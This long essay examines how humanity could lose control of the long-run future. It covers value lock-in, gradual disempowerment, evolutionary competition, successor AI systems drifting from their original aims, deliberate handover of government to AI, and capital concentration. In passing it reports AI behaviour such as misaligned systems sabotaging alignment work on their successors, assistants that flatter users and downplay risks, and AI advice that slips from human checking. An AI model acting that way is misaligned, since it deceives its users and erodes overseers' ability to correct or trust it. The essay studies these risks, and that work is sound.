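Rulers have some chance of keeping power forever only if their total risk of losing it, added up over all of time, is finite. This requires *h(t)*, the risk per unit of time, to eventually fall faster than 1/*t*. If the risk is the same in each doubling period, *h(t)* falls as 1/*t*, which is just too slow. Rulers therefore have to keep getting better at holding power, and a single piece of bad luck can still end their rule.

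In his 2025 post *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill adds that a group's control can come to cover more things as well as last longer. A group might at first secure only its own position and later begin to entrench particular laws, without anyone having planned it. He hopes that people could use the same process to gain more time to think. The leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month, use that month to decide whether it needed another, and continue for as long as the pauses seemed useful.

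Jacob Watts, a commenter on the post, argued that the two cases differ because rulers who entrench themselves want power throughout, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds about the pause. Watts also noted that another of MacAskill's examples, a temporary constitution that people replace with longer-lasting ones, could itself lead gradually to lock-in.

If escape velocity is possible, a permanent regime has a point of no return much like the one Kokotajlo describes for AI takeover, and that point could come long before the regime has the means to make itself permanent. MacAskill thinks a government could probably reach escape velocity already.

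### What it means to settle a third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose someone scores possible futures today and finds a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a variance of 900. On MacAskill's estimate, a similar calculation in 2100 would give a variance of about 600 on average. That corresponds to a standard deviation of a little over 24 points, a drop of less than a fifth.

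He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. The figure is a personal judgement that he doesn't derive, but it is informative because he argues for early lock-in and still expects most of the variance to remain.

The same figure could describe very different situations. There might be a one-in-three chance that everything becomes fixed by 2100, and otherwise no change at all. In that case, there is a one-in-three chance that no failure could begin after 2100. Or it might be nearly certain that some important matters become fixed, such as who controls most resources, while others remain open. New failures would then almost certainly still be possible, though within narrower limits. Some of the remaining variance could also depend on chance or on what AI systems decide, rather than on human choice.

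### Why expect change to stop now?

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) doubts that much besides extinction would have lasting effects. Longtermists give great weight to the very long-term future. Hutchinson observes that the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries, and that many people have tried to cause lasting change and failed completely. New technology has often upset their plans, and transformative AI would bring a lot of new technology quickly.

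MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that constant change can end, but we would need some reason to think the causes of historical change will run out before concluding that history is similar.

Finnveden and colleagues look at why past governments fell. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. Authoritarian regimes have had trouble with succession, and coups have needed soldiers willing to join or stand aside. The printing press helped spread Protestantism. A world government with loyal, ageless AI would have no foreign enemies, no need for successors and no soldiers who might allow a coup, and eventually there would be no new inventions to threaten it. They say their list isn't exhaustive, and ageing may matter less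 than it seems. They mention an analysis by Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

Hutchinson's point about technology is strongest during the singularity, when a regime might face a century of new weapons and ideologies in a few years. An attempt at lock-in would be most likely to fail then, and most likely to last near technological maturity. Hutchinson also concedes that intuitions from ordinary history may be a poor guide to a world that AI has made unrecognisable. In a comment on the post, MacAskill gave a more than 50 per cent chance that some event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He gave a lower chance to events with predictable effects, but no number.

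### Takeover or competition?

The economist Robin Hanson made a different criticism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common, without anyone taking over.

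A takeover could satisfy the definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in*, and so could competition that always favours the same values, since both leave fewer outcomes likely. But the outcome of a takeover depends on who wins, while such competition leads to much the same outcome whoever was ahead at the start. In that case, early choices may change little except whether the competition happens at all.

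Hanson also denies that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal, and old software stops working properly. Finnveden and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. A city has no exact copy of its founders to consult, and it can't reset its officials to the state they were in on their first day. Hanson's doubt that an AI's values would stay separate from everything else it learns is harder to answer. Finnveden and colleagues share that doubt, and they offer checks and resets as a way to manage any drift.

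Hanson also doesn't see how one power would conquer the world without a sudden leap in AI ability, which he finds implausible. MacAskill relies less on such a leap in his 2025 essay, arguing that even a small lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion, and that separate countries could each fix their own values in place if conquest became difficult enough. Hanson adds that aliens would end any monopoly in roughly a billion years. If so, no monopoly would be permanent, but a billion years is still long enough to matter enormously.

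Hanson's most practical objection is to MacAskill's remedy, institutions strong enough to limit competition and give humanity time to reflect. Hanson thinks such institutions could themselves cause lock-in, and faster than competition would. MacAskill acknowledged this tension in the book as a "lock-in paradox," in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent everything from being locked in. But Hanson complains that MacAskill never considers that the institutions he recommends might cause that wider lock-in.

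Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, took Hanson's emphasis on competition seriously. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He thought technology could plausibly end ageing, disorder and natural disasters as sources of change, but that it had no obvious tendency to end competition between societies. That competition might still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend.

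Karnofsky therefore distinguished three long-run futures. Governments might fix whatever future they liked, or military competition might fill the galaxy with ambitious, hard-working beings who do little except strive for resources. The future might also stay truly open, perhaps because people had taken steps to keep it open. He argued that this century could be the most important one if it determined which of these three futures came about.

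On that defence, early choices still matter, but it gives less support to the view that later failures can be ignored, because if people in this century keep the future open, later people can still ruin it.

### How soon would it happen?

*How can we influence the long-term future?*, an essay on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good), gives a more sceptical forecast. It puts the chance of reaching a steady state within 1,000 years at less than 50 per cent, assuming humanity survives. In a steady state, the balance of power between different values has stopped changing. One reason for the forecast is a general suspicion of any theory implying that the present generation has unusual influence.

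The estimate is weak evidence about whether lock-in will ever happen. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is 1 in 2,000 each year, the probability is only 39 per cent after 1,000 years but more than 99 per cent after 10,000. Karnofsky makes the related point that a society has to keep opposing lock-in to avoid it, but may need to favour it for only a few years to bring it about. Both arguments fail if the yearly chance falls quickly enough, for example because people build lasting protections against lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues would call those protections a limited kind of lock-in.

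The forecast also covers futures in which superintelligence never arrives, so a higher figure for the thousand years after a singularity would be consistent with it. Calendar time may also be misleading, because if AI speeds up politics and war as well as research, a few years could contain as many upheavals as several past centuries. The suspicion of claims to unusual influence still deserves some weight, since many earlier generations have believed they lived at the turning point of history.

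### Would anyone choose it, and how much would it cover?

Lock-in is feasible, but people may not want it. Finnveden and colleagues say that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. They also think disagreement between powerful groups would be a much bigger obstacle than cost.

Still, people could arrive at lock-in for ordinary reasons. If wars and revolutions came much more often, rulers might need unusually stable institutions to survive to old age, and might then find it easy to extend that stability by a few thousand years. In a very rich world, stability might not make anyone less comfortable. Some groups would have decent motives, such as wanting to permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. Others might want to protect themselves from persuasion. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes future decision-makers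 who expect that moral arguments would change how they use their resources, and so bind themselves in advance or arrange never to hear the arguments.

Lock-in might also leave much of the future open. The same paper predicts that groups with different values may divide up the available resources, in which case some might use their share well and others badly. Even if no group could take territory from another, ideas could still spread between them. For example, two states might sign a treaty in 2080 that keeps the peace between them for a million years, but in the year 5000 the citizens of one could still freely convert to a cruel religion.

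## How could humans lose control after a singularity that began well?

If lock-in leaves much of the future open, people could still lose control of the open part. Misaligned AI is the most familiar way this could happen. To consider other ways, suppose the first superintelligent systems have no hidden aims and reliably do what their overseers intend, and that the overseers are a mixture of governments, companies and private people.

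Humans could still lose control after this good start in at least four ways. The economy and the state might stop needing people. Competition might push rivals into an outcome that none of them wanted. AI systems might fail to pass on their aims when they build their successors. Or people might deliberately hand over control because it seems like a good idea.

### When nothing depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, traces what would follow if the economy, culture and the state no longer depended on people. People can steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, but the paper gives more weight to the influence people have because the systems need them. Pay for human work has stayed at around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Because people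 do most of the work and most of the buying, the economy has to produce mostly what they want.

Suppose a company has an AI that makes better investment decisions than its managers, and makes them in seconds. If the company waits for a manager to check each decision, it loses business to rivals that don't wait, so it stops checking. Students expect demand for managers to fall and stop training for the job, which leaves fewer good managers and makes the AI look even better by comparison. As wages shrink relative to output, people's spending has less effect on what companies produce. People might still grow richer for decades, because the whole economy is growing. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

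Governments would have less reason to please their citizens. They built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and they still need officials who will carry out orders. States that are funded by oil instead of taxes on their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and its automated police would not refuse orders to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but the winners might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says.

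Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited its harm. If AI systems write, spread and consume most of a culture, an ideology could flourish even while ruining every human it affected. One small and fairly harmless example began in 2023, when an erratic personality called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and unrelated models from other companies can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

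The obvious remedies for people's loss of influence in one area tend to weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. Families can afford food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the state regulates speech to protect citizens from manipulative AI content, it also gains power over what voters hear. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising for more of it. Kulveit and his colleagues therefore doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check.

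### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply, though only a set of rough notes, argues that every convincing version of this story either depends on misaligned AI or ends with a few humans holding most of the power. People who own capital would still have an income after wages disappeared, and as long as humans had most of the money, they would remain the main customers for culture. It is also hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies would lose power, since they would have truthful superintelligent advisers to warn them and would be few enough to strike a deal. The guess given in the notes is that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

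This is a good reply to the claim that *all* humans would lose control, but few people will find it reassuring, because in the world it describes only a few dozen people out of several billion can still direct the systems that determine what happens. According to the notes, this could happen without anyone plotting a coup, because those at the top could leave outcomes to markets and competition.

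One of the original co-authors, in a comment on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, defended the stronger claim, arguing that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might be unable to solve collective action problems, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. The commenter imagined an arms race between small states with superintelligent diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make irrevocable threats before the other side did, and a less sophisticated state might reject any power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later. The commenter wasn't sure which was more likely, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

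Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. The assumption here is only that each AI obeys its own overseer. Such an AI will help its owner dismiss the last human employee, and it has no reason to object that a million owners are doing the same thing. An AI aligned with what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection might well object.

The notes also make the best case they can for the other side, which their author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but don't quite represent their users either. People come to think it's fine for an AI to spend resources on its own projects. They buy assistants that flatter them and play down the long-term risks, and they dismiss warnings from people with more truthful assistants as snobbery. Those who worry most about this use AI less, so their share of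 the economy shrinks. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned, so it isn't quite a singularity that began well, although it might look like one to people living through it.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies usually argue over new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change their course. They also react to what they expect. Even a sound bank will fail if enough depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore predicts that the approach of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, or "social singularity", before the AI itself arrives.

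The complaint is partly unfair, because *Gradual Disempowerment* does ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. Its answer is that those who resist automation would lose ground to those who don't. But Jedlička is right that a smooth, gradual loss of control is only one possibility. An upheaval could also preserve human influence or speed up its loss. A mass movement might keep people in important jobs, or frighten a government into automating its police ten years early.

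*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability for AI agents, says humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will probably keep these powers formally, but their votes may not change anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

That second condition bears on another argument for deferral. The notes suggest that a slow process leaves plenty of time to respond, with better information and help from powerful AI, so the problem can be left for later. By contrast, a coup or an AI takeover might be unstoppable by the time anyone saw it coming. Waiting makes sense as long as the means of response last longer than the delay. A strike, for example, works only while somebody still needs the strikers, and people might not agree that they need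 to strike until their labor is no longer needed.

Gradual disempowerment might also take only a few years, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He calls it the "Phase 2" problem, which remains after people have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse. If the process took only a few years, it could become irreversible before the singularity was over, whereas the cause of a slower loss of control would come after the singularity.

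### What the early evidence can tell us

Nobody can yet measure disempowerment across a civilisation, but researchers have looked for it in conversations with AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of them, Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Since the researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards, they mostly rated whether a conversation could cause such harm.

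Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, in which the AI might distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked for romantic messages to send word for word, with instructions on when to send them, and then immediately asked for the next one. A few later regretted sending them and said "it wasn't me". Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In feedback submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, such conversations seemed to become more common, though the kinds of people who sent feedback may also have changed.

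These results provide little evidence about economies or states. Under this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. But the approval ratings are relevant to the larger argument, because customer demand won't correct the problem if people like the interactions that weaken their judgement. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because their human members have stopped thinking for themselves, important work could drift away from human values while humans still officially do it.

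The economic evidence is harder to interpret. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), studies disagree about whether aggregate data yet show AI displacing workers. Wages may also be a poor warning sign. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share of output is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrial economies it examined, so a technology that reduced that share could raise pay. Kulveit and his colleagues draw a similar curve for a future in which AI takes over one task after another, with wages rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete. If wages follow that curve, workers could infer almost nothing about their bargaining power in the next decade from good pay rises in this one.

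*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that, without redistribution, the gains from faster growth would probably go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centres, or might even be administered by AI itself. Redistribution needn't weaken democracy. *Resolving the automation paradox* gives the example of Norway, which has remained a democracy while putting its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found the oil, so its example supports building the institutions before the money arrives.

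### Competition that nobody chose

The hopeful reply to gradual disempowerment relied on a small number of leaders striking a deal. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what would happen if they couldn't. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This excludes an imperfect compromise between the main powers, as well as competition that people set up for a purpose, such as elections. An evolutionary future could be good or bad under this definition.

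Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi argues that agriculture wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it, whereas the writer Jared Diamond called it humanity's worst.

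Governments whose AI systems obey them perfectly could similarly end up with a result that nobody intended. Suppose much of the population consists of digital minds, which their makers can copy and edit. One country edits its workers to need less leisure, and its economy pulls ahead. Its rivals would rather not do the same, but they follow to avoid falling behind. The next edit removes some of the workers' interest in friendship, and another makes them more afraid of failure. After fifty rounds, edited minds also run the ministries, and they no longer see what was wrong with the first edit.

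Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes futures in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates everything people care about. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom's later work, digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete. Assadi also imagines settlers spreading through space. Those who use resources for anything except making more settlers slowly lose ground to those who don't, and the universe eventually belongs to agents that want little except to reproduce and claim more of it.

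Competition could have lasting effects in two ways. It might settle into an equilibrium that technological progress no longer disturbs. Or it might change what the competitors want, so that even if they later agree to stop competing, competition will have shaped the future they choose. The second is worse for anyone counting on a later correction, because those who could make the correction would no longer want to.

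Governments in rich countries often restrict profitable activities and survive, but Assadi gives two reasons to doubt that this will last. First, incomes are far above subsistence, which leaves room for wasteful choices, but they can't grow forever if a fixed amount of resources can produce only so much wealth, and population growth could then use up the surplus. Second, technology changes so fast that the institutions best suited to one level of it don't have time to displace the rest before the next level arrives. Both conditions might end after the singularity, when progress slows.

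### Three ways to escape

Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could ban the edits that give each country an advantage. It might form by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi notes that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. But if several countries accelerate together, the rivalry continues. A world government would also have to last, because if it dissolved after a million years, competition could still shape nearly all the remaining time.

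Powers might instead coordinate without a government above them. For example, in the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. They enforced these rules themselves.

States have more trouble committing to agreements. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory in that proportion to avoid fighting. The stronger country now has more land and can make new demands. If it can't commit to not making them, the weaker one may prefer to fight at once. Assadi discusses whether rivals might jointly build robots to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the design. In a 2015 programming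 contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to experts but would accept fake warheads as real. The winning program passed fake warheads by changing how many bytes of data the check used. AI systems could perhaps prove their intentions by showing each other their code, but if they resemble today's machine-learning systems, they may not understand their own code much better than people understand their brains.

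If defense had a strong enough advantage over attack, nobody would need to coordinate. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. Groups in the far future might compete hard for a while, reach a safe position, and then live as they like. This would require patience, and the competition might have changed what they wanted by then.

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound, leaving aside futures in which humanity dies out or uncontrolled AI takes over first:

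P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who gives each factor a probability of 50 per cent has to accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi concludes that a person needs very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. The formula requires a little less confidence than that, since someone who is 80 per cent sure of each escape, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a lower bound of only 0.8 per cent. But 80 per cent may be too high for the second escape, because a world that never formed a government probably contains a lot of mistrust, which makes treaties harder too. The bound also assumes that competition is certain to win if all three escapes fail.

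AI companies and governments already face a mild version of the problem. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted Amodei on an international speed limit for AI. He wanted countries to attempt one but expected it to be very difficult because a lead in AI brings such a large military advantage.

An evolutionary future would usually be caused by what happens after the singularity, since the competitors could still form a government or sign a treaty long afterwards. The singularity might make this much easier or harder, depending on how many powers emerge from it and how well each can monitor the others. Assadi doubts that anyone can do much about the problem in advance. If competition drives history more than decisions do, a decision to prevent such a future may not achieve much. Promoting a world government would also make a lasting global tyranny more likely.

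### A thousand generations of successors

Even a world without rivals would probably keep replacing its AI systems. If each system designs the next, the aims people gave the first one have to carry over at every replacement.

Suppose each generation has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to pass on its aims, the failures are independent of one another, and nobody ever repairs one. The chance that the original aims survive *n* generations is

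(1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If each new generation of AI has a one in 1,000 risk of losing the original aims, the chance that they last 1,000 generations is about 37 per cent. If the risk is one in a million, the chance is about 99.9 per cent. We don't know how long 1,000 generations would take. It would be 500 years with a new system every six months, but less than 20 with a new one every week. Even at a risk of one in a million, the aims would have only about an even chance of lasting 693,000 generations, or about 13,000 years at one a week. For the aims to last in the very long run, the risk has to keep falling, and the same is true for rulers who want to keep power forever.

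The assumption of independence is doubtful, because each generation would probably use the same methods to check its successor. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is sound and never fails, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw which causes a failure in 1 per cent of generations. The risk for the first generation is again 0.1 per cent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 generations rises from 37 per cent to about 90 per cent. This is roughly the chance that the method is sound, because a flawed method would almost certainly fail within 1,000 generations. Survival would then depend almost entirely on which method people or AI systems adopted at the start and whether they could still replace it later.

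Small changes may also build up without any single failure. Suppose each system accepts a successor if the two agree on at least 999 out of 1,000 test questions about right and wrong. If each successor changed its answer to just one question, and a different one each time, every successor would pass, but the thousandth would disagree with the original on all 1,000 questions. Comparing every successor with a stored copy of the original would catch this, provided the old questions still made sense.

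Such changes could also push every generation the same way, because developers keep the systems that customers like or that win contracts. Developers sometimes train AI using a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

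The risk might also change as the systems improve. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if the early systems are aligned well enough, millions of them will work on alignment far faster than humans could, and each generation will be better aligned than the last. If they aren't, they will make little progress and may sabotage the work. On this view, systems rarely stay slightly misaligned for long, so a singularity that began well would probably continue well. The argument depends on the systems being able to recognise good alignment work, which gets harder when they are checking successors much more capable than themselves.

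AI already helps to build its own successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, said the company didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another entirely on its own. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he also warned against relying too much on AI-generated safety research, because the systems that produce it may not be trustworthy.

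Perfect honesty wouldn't remove the problem. An aligned system might tell its owner that it can build a far more profitable successor with a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and that a competitor will release something similar next month. The owner might well agree. After seven such decisions, the chance that the original aims have survived is less than half. In that case, the failure can be avoided as long as an owner can still refuse, which may be long after the singularity. But if the cause is a flawed method of checking alignment that everyone adopted during the singularity and nobody could later replace, the failure began before the first successor misbehaved.

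### Handing over on purpose

People might also decide that AI should govern. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone should want this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said early in the month that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all control over the future. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

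Three days later, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei held a very different view. They thought humans would and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, which summarised the report. Anthropic disputed this and said it trains Claude to preserve human control.

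Amodei replied in a long post, much of which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, Amodei argued, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Amodei distinguished letting AI run the world from letting it carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times noted that Amodei hadn't addressed some earlier remarks, including a late-2024 prediction that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. That prediction wasn't a recommendation, but it may explain why people were suspicious.

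The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave, takes a more provisional position. Anthropic expects to give AI systems more freedom to act as trust in them grows. It considers granting AI systems power that nobody could take back a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it would like to avoid for now where possible. The phrase "for now" leaves much more room for a later handover than Amodei's argument does, since by his reasoning better AI would not justify autocracy any more than good government does.

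The line between doing tasks and governing is also blurry. Designing a drug is only a task, but a system that sets interest rates, allocates hospital beds or decides which prisoners to release is also governing. A country could hand over control of its government without ever voting to do so, by delegating many such jobs, each for good reasons.

Advice can turn into power in the same way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only talk to its user. The system gains influence as fast as the user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how fast that happens. A minister might check every recommendation in the first year, find nothing wrong, and by the fifth year sign them unread. A test before launch might have correctly shown that no single answer could do much harm, but that result depended on the minister continuing to check.

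### Is it a failure if the AI governs well?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand control to AI could be a grave mistake. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in every respect. People don't let a ten-year-old make big decisions, and the wisest human might look like one next to a superintelligence. A handover might even increase people's effective control, if the AI got them more of what they wanted than they could get for themselves.

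One problem with comparing a superintelligent government to a parent is that children grow up and take over. Other adults can also judge parents, but nobody would be in a similar position to judge the government, so people would have to trust its account of much of what it did.

Amodei's objection applies even if the AI governs well, because he treats self-government as valuable in itself. The philosopher Adam Bales, in a distinction that Chin and colleagues discuss, says AI could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get the things they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. A kind and competent AI government needn't incapacitate anyone and might interfere with people's lives less than today's governments do, but it would still disenfranchise everyone.

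If humans permanently hand over power to an AI that governs well, they lose control. But this counts as a failure, meaning that it makes the long-run future far worse, only if self-government is a large part of what makes a future good. Reasonable people disagree about whether it is. Someone who cares mainly about suffering and happiness may see no loss, while someone who thinks people should shape their own history may see a catastrophe even if everyone lives very comfortably.

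People might agree to keep the power to dismiss a governing AI, since they can't know in advance that it will govern well for ten thousand years. That power would do little harm while nobody wanted to use it, but a frightened public might dismiss a good government in the middle of an epidemic because of a rumour. Some agreements also work only if nobody can withdraw. Two hostile powers might accept an AI as the permanent judge of their border precisely because neither could dismiss it after an unwelcome ruling. The best case for an irrevocable handover is therefore probably a narrow one, in which people give up a specific power to escape a specific danger and keep their other powers.

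People's last chance to keep control would usually come after the singularity, when they gave up their veto permanently. But they could lose that chance earlier without noticing. If only the AI has known how to run hospitals, courts and power stations for a century, people may vote to dismiss it and find that they lost the power to do so generations earlier.

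## What would a permanent inability to act in the world look like?

People could keep full control of their AI systems and still have no way to affect anything beyond their own surroundings. Suppose ten million people live comfortably on a distant moon, with fair elections and honest, obedient AI advisers. They learn that a neighbouring power is creating digital minds and torturing them for fun. They all want to stop this, but they have nothing the neighbour wants to buy, no weapon that could reach it and no court that could hear the case.

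The systems that run these people's moon still obey them, so they haven't lost control. They have aims and may be perfectly free, but they are unable to act because they have no means of affecting the wider world. Their AI advisers have the same problem, because an AI system loyal to people who lack those means lacks them too.

Most people today can't do much about the wider world, but few are stuck that way, because they can earn money, join a movement or outlive their opponents. An inability to act becomes permanent when people can't end it themselves and nobody else ever will.

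### When influence depends on property

Once AI does all work better and more cheaply than people, people's economic influence depends on what they own. L Rudolf L, who writes about AI and society, argues that capital will then matter more than ever. Capital here means factories, data centres, software and the money that pays for them.

Today, money is a poor substitute for talent. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Rich people often can't tell who is talented, talented people are rare, and many of the best care about something other than pay. AI would remove most of these obstacles, because anyone who could afford the computing power could run a thousand copies of the best engineer. An established company could then buy anything a brilliant newcomer with no money had to offer.

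L Rudolf L accepts that nobody need go hungry in this world, since even a small share of its enormous wealth could support everyone, but fears a static society in which the people who were rich when AI replaced labour stay on top permanently.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why inequality might stop correcting itself. Until now, capital has lost value as people accumulated more of it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich save more, the return on capital falls and wages rise. Robots that could use the extra hammers would remove this limit. Each new robot would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to owners of capital would approach 100 per cent.

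Ownership is already much more unequal than income. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation, the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

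But people don't all save at the same rate. Suppose two families start equally rich and earn 30 per cent a year on their capital. One reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the other 60 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 27 and 18 per cent a year. After 50 years, the first family is about 40 times as rich as the second. A family that spent everything could never recover, because its members would have no wages to save.

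Reckless heirs have also squandered many great fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to guard against this with trusts that stop their descendants from spending quickly, and perhaps with AI systems that can commit to an investment policy more firmly than people can.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owning everything at the start would keep humans in charge, even if the transition were peaceful and the law protected their property. He compares human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost most of their relative power within one or two centuries, even though they started out controlling politics and owning most of the capital, which the new factories and railways needed in huge amounts.

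Millidge thinks the aristocrats' main problem was that the most valuable capital changed from land to factories, which often belonged to newcomers who had started small and reinvested their profits. Aristocrats could in theory have bought a share of everything, but nobody could buy shares in a business that didn't exist yet or didn't need outside money. Even today an ordinary investor can't own a share of every start-up. Owners also know less than managers about what a company is doing, and that gap would widen if the managers were AI systems working faster than any shareholder could follow.

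A small leak would be enough to dilute the original owners. If they lose 1 per cent of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment and never win any back, their share after *n* rounds is

0.99ⁿ.

It falls to half after 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 229. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, but Millidge still expects the whole process to take decades or even centuries, and thinks most people would live far better during that time than they do now.

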